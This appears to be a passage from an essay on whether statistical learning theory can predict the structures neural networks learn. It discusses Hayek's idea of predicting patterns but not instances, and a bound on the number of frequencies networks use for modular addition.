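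The symmetry of the text explains the circle of months by Lange's standard. Batterman and Rice's standard also requires showing why the architecture and the seed are irrelevant to the circle. The teacher-student theorems do something similar for the overlaps by proving that the remaining details of the weights stop mattering as the number of inputs grows. No comparable proof exists for the features of a large language model. Observing the circle in every run is not enough to explain it by either standard.

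Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their view, learning mechanics would make exact predictions but would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. To illustrate the difficulty, they invite readers to write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats by the pixels of a photograph.

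Interpretability researchers could still use the theory to test their assumptions, for instance that features are directions or that only a few are active at a time. The theory could also explain how circuits form during training, much as evolution explains how organs arose. Interpretability research would supply phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the waves that networks use for modular addition.

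This division of labor is more modest than the conclusion that statistical theory can derive organized structure. Simon and colleagues also accept that a theory of learning requires a theory of data. They observe that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, and they list identifying these statistics as an open problem. The table of word pairs is one candidate. A theory based on it starts from the words themselves, so questions of meaning are not entirely out of reach.

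### Predicting the pattern but not the instance

Some structures are predictable in kind but not in their particular form. They fall between structures that every run shares and structures that follow no rule. The economist Friedrich Hayek described such cases in his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, arguing that a theory of a complex system can often predict only the kind of pattern that will appear. The theory of evolution, for example, does not predict which species will arise, but observations could still refute it because it rules out some events, such as horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals.

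Modular addition is a case of this kind. McCracken and colleagues treat the frequencies that a network learns as random draws and calculate how many it needs. Suppose that a network adding $i$ and $j$ modulo $n$ uses $m$ random frequencies $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and gives the answer $k$ the score

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k-i-j)\Big).$$

The correct answer scores $m$. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $\rho$, it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ if

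$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For a modulus of $n = 113$, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a hundred times as large, nine are enough. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

The theorem applies statistical theory to an organized structure, and it holds even though the frequencies differ between runs. But it assumes that the neurons compute waves. Interpretability researchers discovered these waves by examining the internals of trained networks rather than by averaging over runs, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed them in further experiments.

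A prediction about a pattern is useful only if it rules something out, and a claim such as "every network learns some helpful features" rules out almost nothing. The claim that the number of frequencies in deep networks grows roughly logarithmically with $n$ would have been wrong if the number had grown in proportion to $n$. McCracken and colleagues also mention single-frequency solutions, which are possible but rare and appeared only at the edge of the settings they tried.

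The training setup affects what depends on the seed. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings (vectors that represent the input numbers) learns all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies. For $n=113$, every such run would learn the same 56 frequencies, so a theory could predict the complete set. With trainable embeddings or more layers, a network learns only a few frequencies, and the seed helps determine which ones.

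The data also affect which features runs share. Months and modular addition are both symmetric under shifts, and networks learn waves from both. But neighboring months occur together more often than distant ones, which makes the slowest wave the strongest, so every run should learn the same circle. Addition modulo a prime favors no frequency, so the frequencies a network learns can vary from run to run. A theory of the data could therefore show in advance that some details, such as these frequencies, can't be predicted from it.

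*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's methodology, distinguishes two obstacles to exact prediction. Researchers may lack the necessary data, or the theory may be too underspecified to yield an exact prediction even from complete data. Economists usually lack the data, but people who train neural networks largely avoid this problem because they can record every weight at every step. Anyone with the code, the data and the seed can even carry out a run to see which frequencies the network learns.

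We lack a theory that predicts the learned frequencies from the starting weights without running the training. The theorem of McCracken and colleagues cannot do this because it treats the frequencies as random from the outset, but a more detailed theory might. For example, if networks tend to learn the frequencies that happen to be slightly stronger in their starting weights, one could predict which frequencies a particular run will learn before training starts, even though they would remain random across the ensemble of runs.
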